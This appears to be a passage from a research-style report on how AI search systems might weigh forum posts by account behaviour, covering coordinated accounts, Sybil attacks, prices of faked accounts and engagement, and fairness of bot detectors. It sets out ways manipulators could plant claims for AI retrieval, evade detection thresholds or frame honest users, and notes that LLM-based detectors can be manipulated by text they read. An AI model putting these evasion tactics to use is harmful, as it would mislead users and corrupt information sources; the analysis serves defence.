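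One test of this method compared 244 posts from January 2025 by a breaking-news account on X with articles in Google News. The method estimated the account's reliability at 0.66, and a manual check put the true figure at 0.74. It judged 80 percent of the individual posts correctly, compared with 93 to 95 percent of claims by two politicians, because less had been published about such recent events. There may be nothing published to compare with one customer's complaint about a battery.

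Agreement is also misleading when sources copy each other. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that most methods of this kind start by weighting all sources equally, so the result can depend on the majority. Suppose 20 coordinated accounts disagree with three independent ones on every question. The 20 win the first vote and get perfect reliability scores, while the other three get zero, so every later round repeats the mistake.

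Some methods look for copying by checking whether sources share many errors. This doesn't work when the copied source makes few errors, and it requires some idea of which claims are wrong. Account behavior could help because links between accounts can be visible before anyone knows which claims are true. The survey describes a study that used follows and retweets on Twitter for this purpose.

### Should behavior stand in for a track record?

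An AI system needs to know how reliably a source is right, and account behavior is at best a substitute for a record of accuracy. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) shows how poor a substitute can be. The Google researchers extracted 2.8 billion facts from web pages and used them to estimate each site's accuracy. In a sample of 2,000 websites, these estimates were almost unrelated to PageRank, a measure of popularity based on links.

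The researchers also inspected 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Most of the popular gossip sites they checked were in the top 15 percent for PageRank and the bottom half for accuracy.

Follower count measures popularity much as PageRank does, although PageRank isn't an account signal. The superspreader research described earlier also supports using track records, since accounts' earlier low-credibility posts predicted their later influence far better than bot scores did.

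An account's record of accuracy can be a poor guide to its next claim. Someone who is always right about gardening may be wrong about medicine, and Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable source can suddenly start spreading falsehoods if its account is hacked. A sudden change in the account's behavior, such as its posting rate or subject, might reveal the hack before there are enough false claims to damage its record.

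### Accounts with little history

Most sources have hardly any track record. In Dong and colleagues' data, 74 percent of web pages yielded fewer than five facts. *Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities* (2020) states that most people who write online make only a few claims, and that bad estimates of their reliability make fact verification worse.

A sensible approach is to start with the average for accounts of that kind and adjust it as evidence accumulates:

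estimated accuracy = (k × group average + claims found correct) / (k + claims checked)

Here k is the number of checked claims at which the account's own record counts as much as the group average. The table uses a group average of 0.8 and k = 10.

| Claims checked | Claims correct | Share correct | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unknown | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
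| 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

For a single claim, a new account with an estimated accuracy of 0.80 should get the same source weight as an established account with a measured accuracy of 0.80. A lack of history makes the estimate less certain, but it isn't a reason to set the estimate below the average.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon treat missing information as a bad sign. They give a source of unknown type a prior of 0.35, less than the 0.40 for user-generated content. A low prior can also be hard to raise. When they let the priors change with feedback, blogs and user-generated content kept their original values because those sources never reached the top five. A system could avoid this by occasionally retrieving new accounts on purpose and checking what they say.

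Lu and colleagues start every source with the same score, but their method favors sources that have been in use longer. If each answer changes the score by one point, a source that has been right 600 times and wrong 400 times gains 200 points, while a new source that has been right all ten times gains only 10.

Dong and colleagues start by assuming an accuracy of 0.8 and, in one version of their method, combine pages that have too few facts with others from the same site. An AI system could similarly judge a new account by the average for new accounts on the same forum.

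A behavior flag could slightly lower an account's starting estimate, for example to 0.75. If the account then got 45 of 50 checked claims right, its estimate would be 0.875, compared with 0.883 without the flag. A mistaken flag therefore matters less as the record grows, though few forum users will ever have 50 claims checked.

### Twenty accounts against three

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a vacuum cleaner's battery lasts two years, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. Twenty accounts say it does. A detector groups them together because they all posted within ten minutes and have shared the same shop links for months. Three accounts with no connection to each other say the battery fails sooner. Each of the 20 accounts has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and each of the three has a ratio of 2.

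The 20 accounts, counted separately, multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,325. The three denials divide the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. The resulting odds are about 416 to 1 in favor of the claim, a probability of 99.8 percent.

If the cluster counts once, the odds are 1.5/8, or about 5 to 1 against the claim, and its probability is 16 percent.

The grouping has to happen before the ranking. Otherwise, if the model receives only five passages, the 20 similar posts could take all five places and crowd out the denials.

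Counting the 20 as one reverses the answer, so a mistake by the detector would be serious. In an earlier example, a detector wrongly grouped five customers, but the probability fell only from 99.9 to 80 percent because nobody disagreed with them. Here, if the 20 were really independent customers, the system would confidently reject a claim that is almost certainly true.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured the harm of counting independent reports from the same source as one. They gave models three reports from each of two sources and told them to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol still followed the instruction in every case. Their probabilities were almost exactly right before the instruction and typically about 21 percentage points off after it.

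The denials can outweigh the 20 accounts even if the accounts aren't perfect copies of each other. The accounts outweigh the denials only if they are equivalent to more than 5.1 independent accounts, because 1.5 to the power of 5.1 is about 8. According to the effective-number formula given earlier, this requires the correlation between their errors to be below about 0.15.

Even that threshold is too high for yes/no claims. In Shao and colleagues' exact calculations, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 carried as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88. If each of the 20 accounts is right 60 percent of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.5, their model puts the threshold at about 0.03, so slight dependence would be enough to reverse the answer.

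If the detector is unsure whether accounts are connected, the system can use a method described in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014). The first account gets a full vote, and each later account's vote is multiplied by the chance that it did not copy the claim from each account already counted. Suppose any two of the accounts have an 80 percent chance of being connected, and connected accounts copy 90 percent of their claims. The second account then gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28 of a vote, and the third gets 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08. All 20 together get about 1.4 votes, which makes the odds 4.6 to 1 against the claim.

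The three denials should be checked in the same way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that a source can also depend on another by deliberately contradicting it. If a competitor ran all three accounts that denied the claim, and they were also counted as one source, the odds would be only 4 to 3 against the claim.

### Four designs when the signal is wrong

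A system can exclude a flagged account's post, rank it lower, attach a note for the model, or treat the flag only as a reason to search for confirmation. If the detector misses a manipulator, all four designs treat that account's posts as normal. They differ in how they handle an honest post from a wrongly flagged account.

The table uses the earlier figures, with a likelihood ratio of 4 for a claim from an honest account and 2.4 for one from a flagged account. The claim seemed 50 percent likely beforehand, so its probability would be 80 percent if the author were known to be honest.

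| Design | What happens to the post | Resulting probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | The model never reads it | 50% |
| Rank lower | The model reads it only if little else competes | 80% if read, 50% if not |
| Annotate | The model reads it with a note | About 70% if the model adjusts correctly |
| Search for confirmation | The system looks for independent evidence | 91% if one ordinary account agrees, about 70% if it finds nothing |

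Exclusion does the most damage when the signal is wrong, and the user can't see what is missing. A stricter form of exclusion is to use only approved material. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 287 questions about Iceland's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. A system limited to vetted articles addressed the question in 48.5 percent of evaluations, compared with 91.5 percent for one that searched the web. The vetted articles dated from 2011 to 2013, which explains much of the difference. But reviewers objected to at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35 percent of the web answers.

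Lowering a post's rank is gentler than excluding it only if the post can still reach the model. If the model receives five passages, a post ranked sixth is excluded anyway. If the post does get through, the model may give it full weight, because ranking affects which passages the model receives and not how much weight it gives them. A manipulator's post would get through the same way in a data void, where few other sources compete with it.

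Annotation keeps the post available, but its effect varies greatly between models. In one of Li and Chen's tests, 28 percent of answers were correct without trust scores, 35 percent when the scores appeared only in the prompt, 41 percent when they affected only the ranking, and 46 percent with both. Recommending good sources in the prompt may also have little effect. When Einarsson and colleagues gave their web-search system a list of trusted sites to prefer, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12 to 21 percent.

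Searching for confirmation does the least harm when a flag is wrong. On the hobby forum from earlier, Katyal's detector would flag about 76 of the 1,000 accounts, including 32 run by humans. The system would search for confirmation of those people's claims instead of discarding them. The extra searches take time and money, but only when the system retrieves a post from a flagged account.

The search has to find independent evidence. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed a correctness check. A third of them cited several pages that all traced back to one original source. The researchers propose checking whether a claim is supported by at least two independent origins. Sending several AI agents to investigate doesn't guarantee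 independence, because they may share a model or a document collection (*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, 2026).

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that raises a weak source's grade when an independent chain of sources supports the same claim. It raised the grade in all 603 cases in one test and all 104 in another. The researchers used good sources that they had deliberately graded as weak, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not that it can distinguish good sources from bad.

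Some honest claims will never be confirmed. For example, only one user may have written about a battery that failed after 14 months. If that user's account is flagged, the system could reduce the claim's weight by the small amount the flag justifies and present it as one user's unconfirmed experience. This would lose less information than excluding the claim, and it wouldn't depend on the flag being right.

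### What would a proper test measure?

A developer could have a system use real forum posts to answer questions with known answers, both with and without account signals, and compare the results. The most important measure is how many answers are correct, because a cleaner list of sources doesn't guarantee better answers. The test should also include a version that shuffles the signals randomly among the accounts. If that version improved the answers just as much, the benefit would come from something other than what the signals reveal about the accounts, such as the system reading fewer posts.

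The developer could measure resistance to manipulation by planting false claims from accounts with realistic histories and counting how many of the claims appear in the system's answers. Some of these accounts should try to evade the signals, since real manipulators would.

The test would also have to count the accurate posts by honest new accounts that the system stops using. This loss might not show up in overall accuracy if most questions have other good sources. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should judge defenses against manipulation by their false positives and their effects on source diversity and competition. It warns that a strict filter against promotion may penalize small publishers who legitimately describe their own products.

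None of the studies discussed so far ran this full test with account behavior as the signal. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon counted planted documents but didn't generate answers. Lu and colleagues, Li and Chen and Hwang and colleagues measured answer accuracy with unreliable sources, but they estimated reliability from feedback or agreement. Baidu's source check does use behavior data, but its reported gains don't isolate that data's effect or show how many honest newcomers the check shut out.

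## How can account signals be gamed, and what does it cost?

A manipulator has a reason to fake an account signal whenever the extra influence is worth more than the fake costs. The signal therefore deters manipulation only while:

cost of the account > number of campaigns × (extra earnings per campaign − upkeep per campaign)

Suppose an AI system gives more weight to old accounts than to new ones. An old account costs $30, a recommendation from it earns a marketer $5 more than the same recommendation from a new account, and the activity that keeps it looking normal costs $1 per campaign (all invented figures). A marketer who bought the account for one campaign would lose $26. But the marketer can use the same account to praise a restaurant this month and a vacuum cleaner the next. After eight campaigns, the extra earnings minus upkeep come to $32, which is more than the account's price.

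A platform can also protect the signal by catching accounts sooner. If it has a 20 percent chance of catching an account after each campaign, the account lasts five campaigns on average and brings in $20, which is less than the account's price. If the chance is 10 percent, the account lasts ten campaigns on average and brings in $40.

### One person with many accounts

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, named the trick of posing as many parties at once. His paper is about computer networks, but forums have the same problem because an observer sees only the identities, not who is behind them. Without a central authority to check identities, the only direct way to show that two of them belong to different parties is to set them a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

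A party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass such tests as 50 separate members. If the observer tests identities one after another, a single party can reuse the same computer to pass as any number of members.

Account age is an even weaker test than a puzzle, because waiting uses no resources. Someone who registers 1,000 accounts today will have 1,000 one-year-old accounts in a year.

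Asking members to vouch for each other doesn't solve the problem either. If a forum accepts anyone whom three accepted members vouch for, a manipulator with three accepted accounts can bring in as many fake ones as they like. An AI system that counts an account's ties to trusted accounts would have the same weakness.

### Why newcomers meet distrust

People can also escape a bad reputation when new identities are easy to get. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this with a repeated game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, neither gets any. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Anyone can take a new name for free.

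If everyone treated newcomers well, a player could cheat, change names and cheat again. Established players can prevent this by sometimes cheating newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway until they have a record. Because of these "dues", a player with a good name would lose more by starting over under a new one than they would gain by cheating.

If a share α of people is replaced each round, the dues waste α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce. That loss is about 5 percent when turnover is 10 percent, and 11 percent when turnover is 20 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. If nobody could change names, almost all of the loss would disappear.

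This result is consistent with the earlier advice not to rate a new account below the average for new accounts, because that average depends on who uses them. If new accounts are free and AI systems trust them, manipulators will use more of them, the average will fall, and honest newcomers will be rated lower too.

The players in this model can't sell their names. Where accounts are for sale, a manipulator can avoid the dues imposed on new accounts by buying one whose previous owner has already met them.

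Charging an entry fee is another option, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can keep out poor honest people.

### Rules that people adapt to

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. If a school admitted students on that basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The paper treats this as a game in which one side publishes a rule and the other can change the features it is judged on, at a cost. People change them only if the cost is less than the benefit of passing, so the rule-maker can set a higher bar to allow for this.

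Suppose honest accounts usually have at least 100 followers, a manipulator gains $5 from being trusted, and fake followers cost one cent each. A manipulator with 99 followers can afford to buy about 500 more, so the threshold for trust has to be around 600 to exclude them. An honest user with 300 followers then fails too, unless they also buy followers.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost that qualified people must bear to pass. Under the paper's assumptions, any rule that handles gaming better than the best rule designed without gaming in mind also increases this burden, and the increase can fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups.

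The best signals are those that a manipulator can't fake without defeating the purpose of the campaign. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer whose message links to malware can't remove the link without making the message useless. A covert marketer can change an account's age, posting rate and wording, but the posts still have to recommend the product. But honest fans also recommend it, so this signal can help locate a possible campaign but can't prove that one exists.

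### What each signal costs to fake

Most platforms send new users a code by text message, so a fake account usually needs a phone number. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks what vendors charge to get past this check on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price per verification was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The global average for X was $0.10, so 1,000 verifications would cost about $100.

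High account prices in one country may not protect its residents, because an operator can register Facebook or Instagram accounts in a cheaper country and use them to post about the first. The researchers found that prices rose before national elections by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. Both apps show phone numbers, so manipulators probably needed local ones. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no such pattern.

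When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts with purchased phone numbers, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another. If a vendor charged $0.26 per attempt and gave no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 at the lower success rate and at most $0.29 at the higher one. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms can recognize and block many virtual numbers but have trouble telling a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary user's.

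The index from the study *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) covers new accounts. Evidence about old accounts is weaker. *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), an article on the little-known news site Novaknown, lists vendors' asking prices on November 2, 2026, but these don't show how well the accounts work or how long they last.

To test how easily engagement can be faked, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought it on seven platforms, not including Reddit, and published the results in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts). According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, about €252 bought more than 100,000 units of fake engagement from over 30,000 accounts in the autumn of 2025, or roughly a quarter of a euro cent per unit.

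The table ranks the signals roughly from cheapest to most expensive to fake.

| Signal | What faking it requires | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Posting rate | Posting more or less often | Almost nothing |
| Profile | A generated picture and biography | Almost nothing |
| Age | An account registered in 2022 | $0.56, compared with $0.09 for a new one |
| Followers and votes | Bought engagement | $0.02 per Reddit upvote; about €0.0025 per unit in the NATO test |
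| Long history | Use of someone else's established account | $0.20 per comment; $15 per post from an account with at least 500 karma (Reddit's points) |
| Ties to trusted accounts | Months of participation, or a takeover | No list price |

Account age was the most important feature in Katyal's detector, yet four years of age adds only about 46 cents to the price of a Reddit account. Follower counts may be nearly as cheap to raise. If followers cost as much as the average unit in the NATO test, taking an account from under 100 followers to 1,000 would cost about €2.30. That difference swayed the models Schuster and colleagues tested.

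One post from an account with 500 karma costs $15, which is 27 times the price of a four-year-old account. The $15 may include other services, but the difference suggests that a community's approval is harder to fake than an account's age. Even so, $15 is little for a company whose product sells for hundreds of dollars, and an attack like the one Zhang and colleagues simulated can succeed with a single comment.

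Posting rate is becoming less useful for another reason. According to a summary of the NATO report in Small Wars Journal, bots are moving from mass spam to fewer, more believable contributions to real conversations.

### Sold and stolen accounts

A bought or stolen account has a genuine history, so its age, followers and old posts look normal. Katyal suggests looking instead for a sudden change in behavior, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. The study didn't test this.

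A test of a detector for accounts that have changed hands would have to include honest people whose posting changes suddenly. New parents, patients with a recent diagnosis and people who have changed jobs may start posting about a new subject. Suppose that 1 in 200 old accounts has changed hands, and a detector flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the others. Only about 7 percent of the flagged accounts would have changed hands.

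An AI system could still use such a weak signal by ignoring the account's record from before the change and treating it as a new account. An honest user's account would count for somewhat less for a while, and a buyer would lose most of what they paid for. The buyer could keep to the old subject for a few months before advertising, which would make the change harder to detect but would also raise the cost of each account.

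### Two years of useful work

The attack on XZ Utils shows that a patient manipulator can earn trust through useful work and then abuse it. XZ Utils is free compression software that most versions of Linux include. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending its maintainer useful improvements. Other accounts with little history pressed the maintainer to share control, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor that March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

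Jia Tan's account would have passed almost any test of age, activity or ties to trusted people. The accounts that pressured the maintainer looked more suspicious, but doubts about them wouldn't have shown that Jia Tan's code was dangerous. Freund found the backdoor by investigating how the software behaved, not who had written it.

Two years of skilled programming is worth it for someone who wants access to servers around the world, but not for someone who wants to promote a restaurant. Language models could make smaller goals like this worth pursuing on forums, where building trust takes less skill. A model that answered one gardening question a day for two years would write 730 posts, which would cost $7.30 at one cent per post (an invented figure). An operator could run hundreds of such accounts at once.

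If the answers were good, the forum would benefit until the account began to deceive people. But an AI system can't predict when that will happen, so it should look for independent confirmation of any claim that could do serious harm, however good the author's record is.

### Making honest people look coordinated

Manipulators could also use the signals against honest users, making them look coordinated by having fake accounts copy their links, wording and posting times. This would work without the victims doing anything, and they may not notice.

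This could work because many detectors group two accounts together if a chain of similar accounts connects them. Suppose two strangers post the same number of links but have none in common, so their similarity is 0. A third account that posts all the links from both has a similarity of about 0.71 to each of them. With the cut-off of 0.5 from the earlier example, all three end up in one cluster.

In the earlier dispute about a vacuum cleaner's battery, 20 coordinated accounts said it lasts two years and three independent users said it doesn't. The table shows what happens if an attacker gets the three users grouped together.

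| How the system treats the three users | Probability that the battery lasts two years |
|---|---|
| Counts them separately | 16% |
| Counts them once, as a group | 43% |
| Ignores them as manipulators | 60% |

The attack does the most damage if the system discards coordinated accounts instead of counting them as one source. The victims would also have trouble clearing themselves, because authentic coordination is hard to tell from inauthentic coordination.

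None of the coordination studies described earlier tested its detector against framing, so it isn't clear how well the attack would work. Two defenses seem promising. A detector could compare the two strangers directly, which would show they have nothing in common. It could also check who posted first, since a copy has to come after the original. An attacker might get around the second check by predicting what the victims will share, but that would be harder.

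Simpler ways to harm competitors are already for sale. One vendor in Novaknown's list sells Reddit downvotes for a cent each and advertises them as a way to push down "a competing post". Labels based on how many people have blocked an account have a similar weakness, because a group can agree to block someone.

Attackers may also target the detector itself. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) shows that detectors built on language models can be manipulated by the text they read.

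### If AI systems start to use the signals

Account age has limited commercial value today, and current prices reflect that. If popular AI systems gave old accounts more weight, marketers would want more of them and prices would probably rise. Higher prices would deter some manipulators, but they would also give people more reason to sell accounts they no longer use, and thieves more reason to steal them. The total effect depends on supply, and large platforms have many abandoned accounts, so the price might not stay high for long.

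Account age would also become a less accurate signal as more old accounts changed hands. A developer who measured how often old accounts were right before the system began using age would have to measure it again afterward, because using age would have changed who was posting from them.

Publishing the rules would make gaming easier. If a labeler announces that it flags accounts for following 300 people in half an hour, an operator can stop at 299. Katyal acknowledges that a list of useful features can help bot builders, but considers publishing it justified because earlier work had already described the features and buying old accounts is a well-known tactic.

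Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't a reliable defense, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Working out an AI system's rules this way could be cheap. At Novaknown's prices, a marketer could buy 50 new Reddit accounts and 50 from 2022 for about $32, post similar claims from both groups, and see which claims the system repeats. Hardt and colleagues accept, though, that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well.

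Keeping a rule secret can even make it less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) proves that in some cases a rule makes more errors when people have to guess it, and calls this increase the "price of opacity". For example, if honest users think a profile needs three completed fields when it needs five, some will stop at three and fail, though they would have completed all five had they known.

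Keeping the rules secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. Outsiders could find the mistakes in Hailey's Labeler, for example, because its code was public. A developer could compromise by publishing which signals the system uses, how much they can change a source's weight and how often they are wrong. The exact cut-offs would stay private, but independent auditors could inspect them. Someone could still discover the cut-offs by experiment, but the public would know enough to object to an unreasonable signal.

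### Reddit's spam enforcement

Platforms can raise the price of manipulation by removing more of it. If a platform removes a share r of fake votes before they have any effect, each vote that survives costs:

price / (1 − r)

If a fake vote costs two cents, removing half of the fakes raises the cost of each surviving vote to four cents, and removing 96 percent raises it to 50 cents. The last few percent of removals therefore raise the cost most. In the NATO test, the Russian network VKontakte removed 96 percent of the fake accounts, the highest rate. Most platforms still had more than half of the fake accounts and engagement after four weeks, so removal had less than doubled the price there.

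Reddit has a strong incentive to get better at catching manipulation, because OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use its posts, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Hutchinson says in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026) that Reddit now checks for suspicious signals as soon as someone creates an account, and uses language models to find subtle coordination. The company says that it stops about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and that users' exposure to spam has fallen by 20 percent in a year. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* adds that Reddit cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day.

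These figures show that Reddit removes a lot of spam, but not what share of it gets through. A fall in views may also mean little for AI search, because a chatbot can still retrieve a planted comment that few people read. Even spam that Reddit removes may already have been used, since one chatbot cited a purchased post within an hour. AI companies that pay Reddit could ask it to notify them immediately when it removes a post or cancels votes, so they can stop using the affected material.

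### Checking for a human

In March 2026, Reddit also began asking some accounts to prove that a human runs them. According to Novaknown, Reddit asks only accounts that it suspects of automation because of their activity or technical signals such as posting speed. Their owners can respond with a passkey (a login stored on a device), Face ID or World ID (a proof-of-personhood service). Where the law requires it, they may have to show a government ID.

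Reddit's human-verification checks should make large automated networks more expensive to run, because somebody has to respond to each one. They do less to stop a marketing firm whose staff can respond themselves. A passkey shows that somebody unlocked a device, but not that this person has only one account. Reddit also allows people to write posts with AI.

Before the checks existed, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to post 1,783 comments on a Reddit debate forum over about four months. Some of the accounts claimed false identities, including that of a rape victim. The forum's moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers told them. Novaknown argues that these accounts would have passed the new check because a researcher was behind each of them.

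### Personhood credentials

A stronger approach is to limit each person to one account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder gets a separate pseudonym on each website. Even if the issuer and the websites share their data, the websites can't link these pseudonyms, and the issuer can't trace what the person does with them.

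Friedman and Resnick described a forerunner of this idea and explained it with an envelope. A person writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The issuer confirms from the signature that this person has never had a pseudonym before, then signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet. The person now has a certified pseudonym that the issuer has never seen. (The real system does this with encryption.)

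Even this design can leak information. The issuer knows when someone requested a credential, so if a new pseudonym appears on a forum a minute later, the issuer can guess whose it is. Friedman and Resnick advise people to wait a random amount of time before using the credential.

Credentials would make it much harder for one person to pass for 20, because each extra account would require another person to lend or sell a credential. But the limit applies per issuer, so someone who qualifies with three issuers might get three accounts. Credentials also don't show that people are honest or independent, since 20 employees of a vacuum cleaner company could each have one.

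If privacy protections prevent anyone from linking a person's pseudonyms, AI systems can't use a good record on one website to support the same person's claims on another. Adler and colleagues accept this kind of limit because they fear that, without a private option, institutions will resort to systems that tie everything people do online to their legal identity. They also warn about unequal access, threats to free expression, the power of issuers and websites, and attacks on the system itself.

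An optional credential may become mandatory in practice. In Friedman and Resnick's model, once certified pseudonyms exist, players distrust everyone who doesn't have one, and soon nobody uses an ordinary name. If AI systems discounted every account without a credential, they could put similar pressure on people who can't get one or are afraid to ask. A system could reduce this pressure by using credentials only to count how many different people support a claim, and giving a single account's claim the same weight with or without one.

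## Who is wrongly discounted, and what recourse do they have?

Honest people lose influence over an AI system's answers when detectors mistake their accounts for those of bots or manipulators. These mistakes probably affect some people more than others, because detectors learn what a normal account looks like from a narrow group of people. *FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 detectors published between 2015 and 2024. Developers trained 94.2 percent of them on data from X, and 84.3 percent mainly on posts in English.

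Ng and colleagues also tested BotBuster, a bot detector its developers had adapted to many languages, on nine collections of labeled accounts. Its average accuracy was 98.7 percent for people who wrote mainly in English and 96.9 percent for everyone else, so errors were more than twice as common in the second group. The gap may be smaller, because two of the collections have identical accuracy figures, and in one of them the shares of English and non-English writers add up to only 68.5 percent, which looks like a copying mistake. Without that collection, the average for non-English writers rises to 97.5 percent. But many of the non-English posts were in widely used European languages, and the detector might do worse on others.

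Detectors with the same accuracy can have different false positive rates, meaning they wrongly flag different shares of humans as bots. In a group of 500 humans and 500 bots, an accuracy of 96.9 percent means 31 errors. The false positive rate is zero if all 31 are missed bots and 6.2 percent if all 31 are wrongly flagged humans. Katyal warns that detectors may wrongly flag non-English speakers and users of minority dialects more often, but the BotBuster figures aren't enough to confirm this.

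### Who resembles a suspect account?

Many kinds of honest people have accounts that could look suspicious. Mistakes are documented for some of these groups and only plausible for others.

| Who | Why the account looks suspicious | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Little or no history | Documented: Botometer gave new accounts with a single tweet scores close to the maximum |
| People who schedule or copy posts | Regular timing, the same text on several sites | Documented: Botometer flagged a German politician whose Facebook posts also went to Twitter automatically |
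| Activists who coordinate | Shared wording, links and posting times | Documented: researchers' software linked 404 accounts that used one gun control app |
| People who share an account or device | Irregular hours, several writing styles | Plausible |
| Displaced people | New account, new location, new contacts | Plausible |
| People who lost an account | The old history is gone | Plausible |
| Whistleblowers | New, anonymous account with one subject | Plausible |

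Even the documented cases may not be mistakes. Some researchers would count the politician's account as partly automated, and linking the activists' accounts is a mistake only if an AI system treats the activists as dishonest.

The case for including whistleblowers rests on an imagined example in *The Devil's Triangle* (Thieltges, Schmidt and Hegelich, 2016). An activist hides her identity for good reason, so she logs on at unusual times, uses an uncommon IP address and has a cartoon as her profile picture. The researchers had noticed that bots often used cartoons or icons, and built a classifier that looked only at the pattern of light and dark in profile pictures. It classified 83.6 percent of accounts correctly. But the humans in the data were verified users, including celebrities, who have little reason to hide their faces, so a person in hiding could easily look more like the bots.

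Ng and colleagues similarly argue that a detector trained on Western accounts might treat normal habits from other cultures as abnormal. Norms for posting frequency, self-presentation and device sharing vary between regions, and in parts of Southeast Asia and Africa people often use social media collectively or to earn money. The study didn't measure how often detectors make this mistake.

Software that links accounts by writing style can also cast suspicion on the wrong person. Investigators use it to find sock puppets, which are multiple accounts secretly run by one person. *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media* (Wyss, 2025) tested such software for bias by gender, native language and age. The software showed none in a closed-world test, where the true author is among the candidates. But when it chose the wrong author, it tended to choose someone who shared a characteristic with the true one.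 If a manipulator's native language is Polish, for example, suspicion might fall on an honest native Polish speaker.

### One cutoff, two error rates

Suppose an AI system discounts every account less than 90 days old. Among honest users, 5 percent of long-established residents and 40 percent of people who recently moved to the country have accounts that new (both figures are invented). The cutoff's false positive rate is therefore eight times as high for recent arrivals, even though the rule doesn't mention where anyone comes from.

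The rule also gives weaker evidence about the recent arrivals. Suppose manipulators own 5 percent of the accounts in each group, and 80 percent of those accounts are under 90 days old.

| | Residents | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 16 | 2 |
| Chance that a flagged account is a manipulator | 46% | 10% |

Applying the same discount to both groups would make it too large for recent arrivals or too small for residents. Comparing accounts with others on the same forum, as suggested earlier for accounts with little history, would help only if the two groups used different forums.

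### Why a detector can't satisfy every standard of fairness

A developer could try to equalize the false positive rates, but this can conflict with another reasonable standard, that a given score should mean the same thing for every group. A well-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica found that black defendants who were not rearrested had received high-risk scores almost twice as often as their white counterparts. The tool's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

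Both findings were correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are usually unavoidable. Applied to manipulators, their three conditions are:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group. For example, of the accounts that get a score of 30 percent, 30 percent really are manipulators, whichever group they belong to.
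2. Honest people have the same average score in both groups.
3. Manipulators have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the detector predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. All three can nearly hold only if one of those two cases is nearly true.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows the conflict for yes/no flags with a rearranged form of the earlier formula for the share of flags that are right:

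false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

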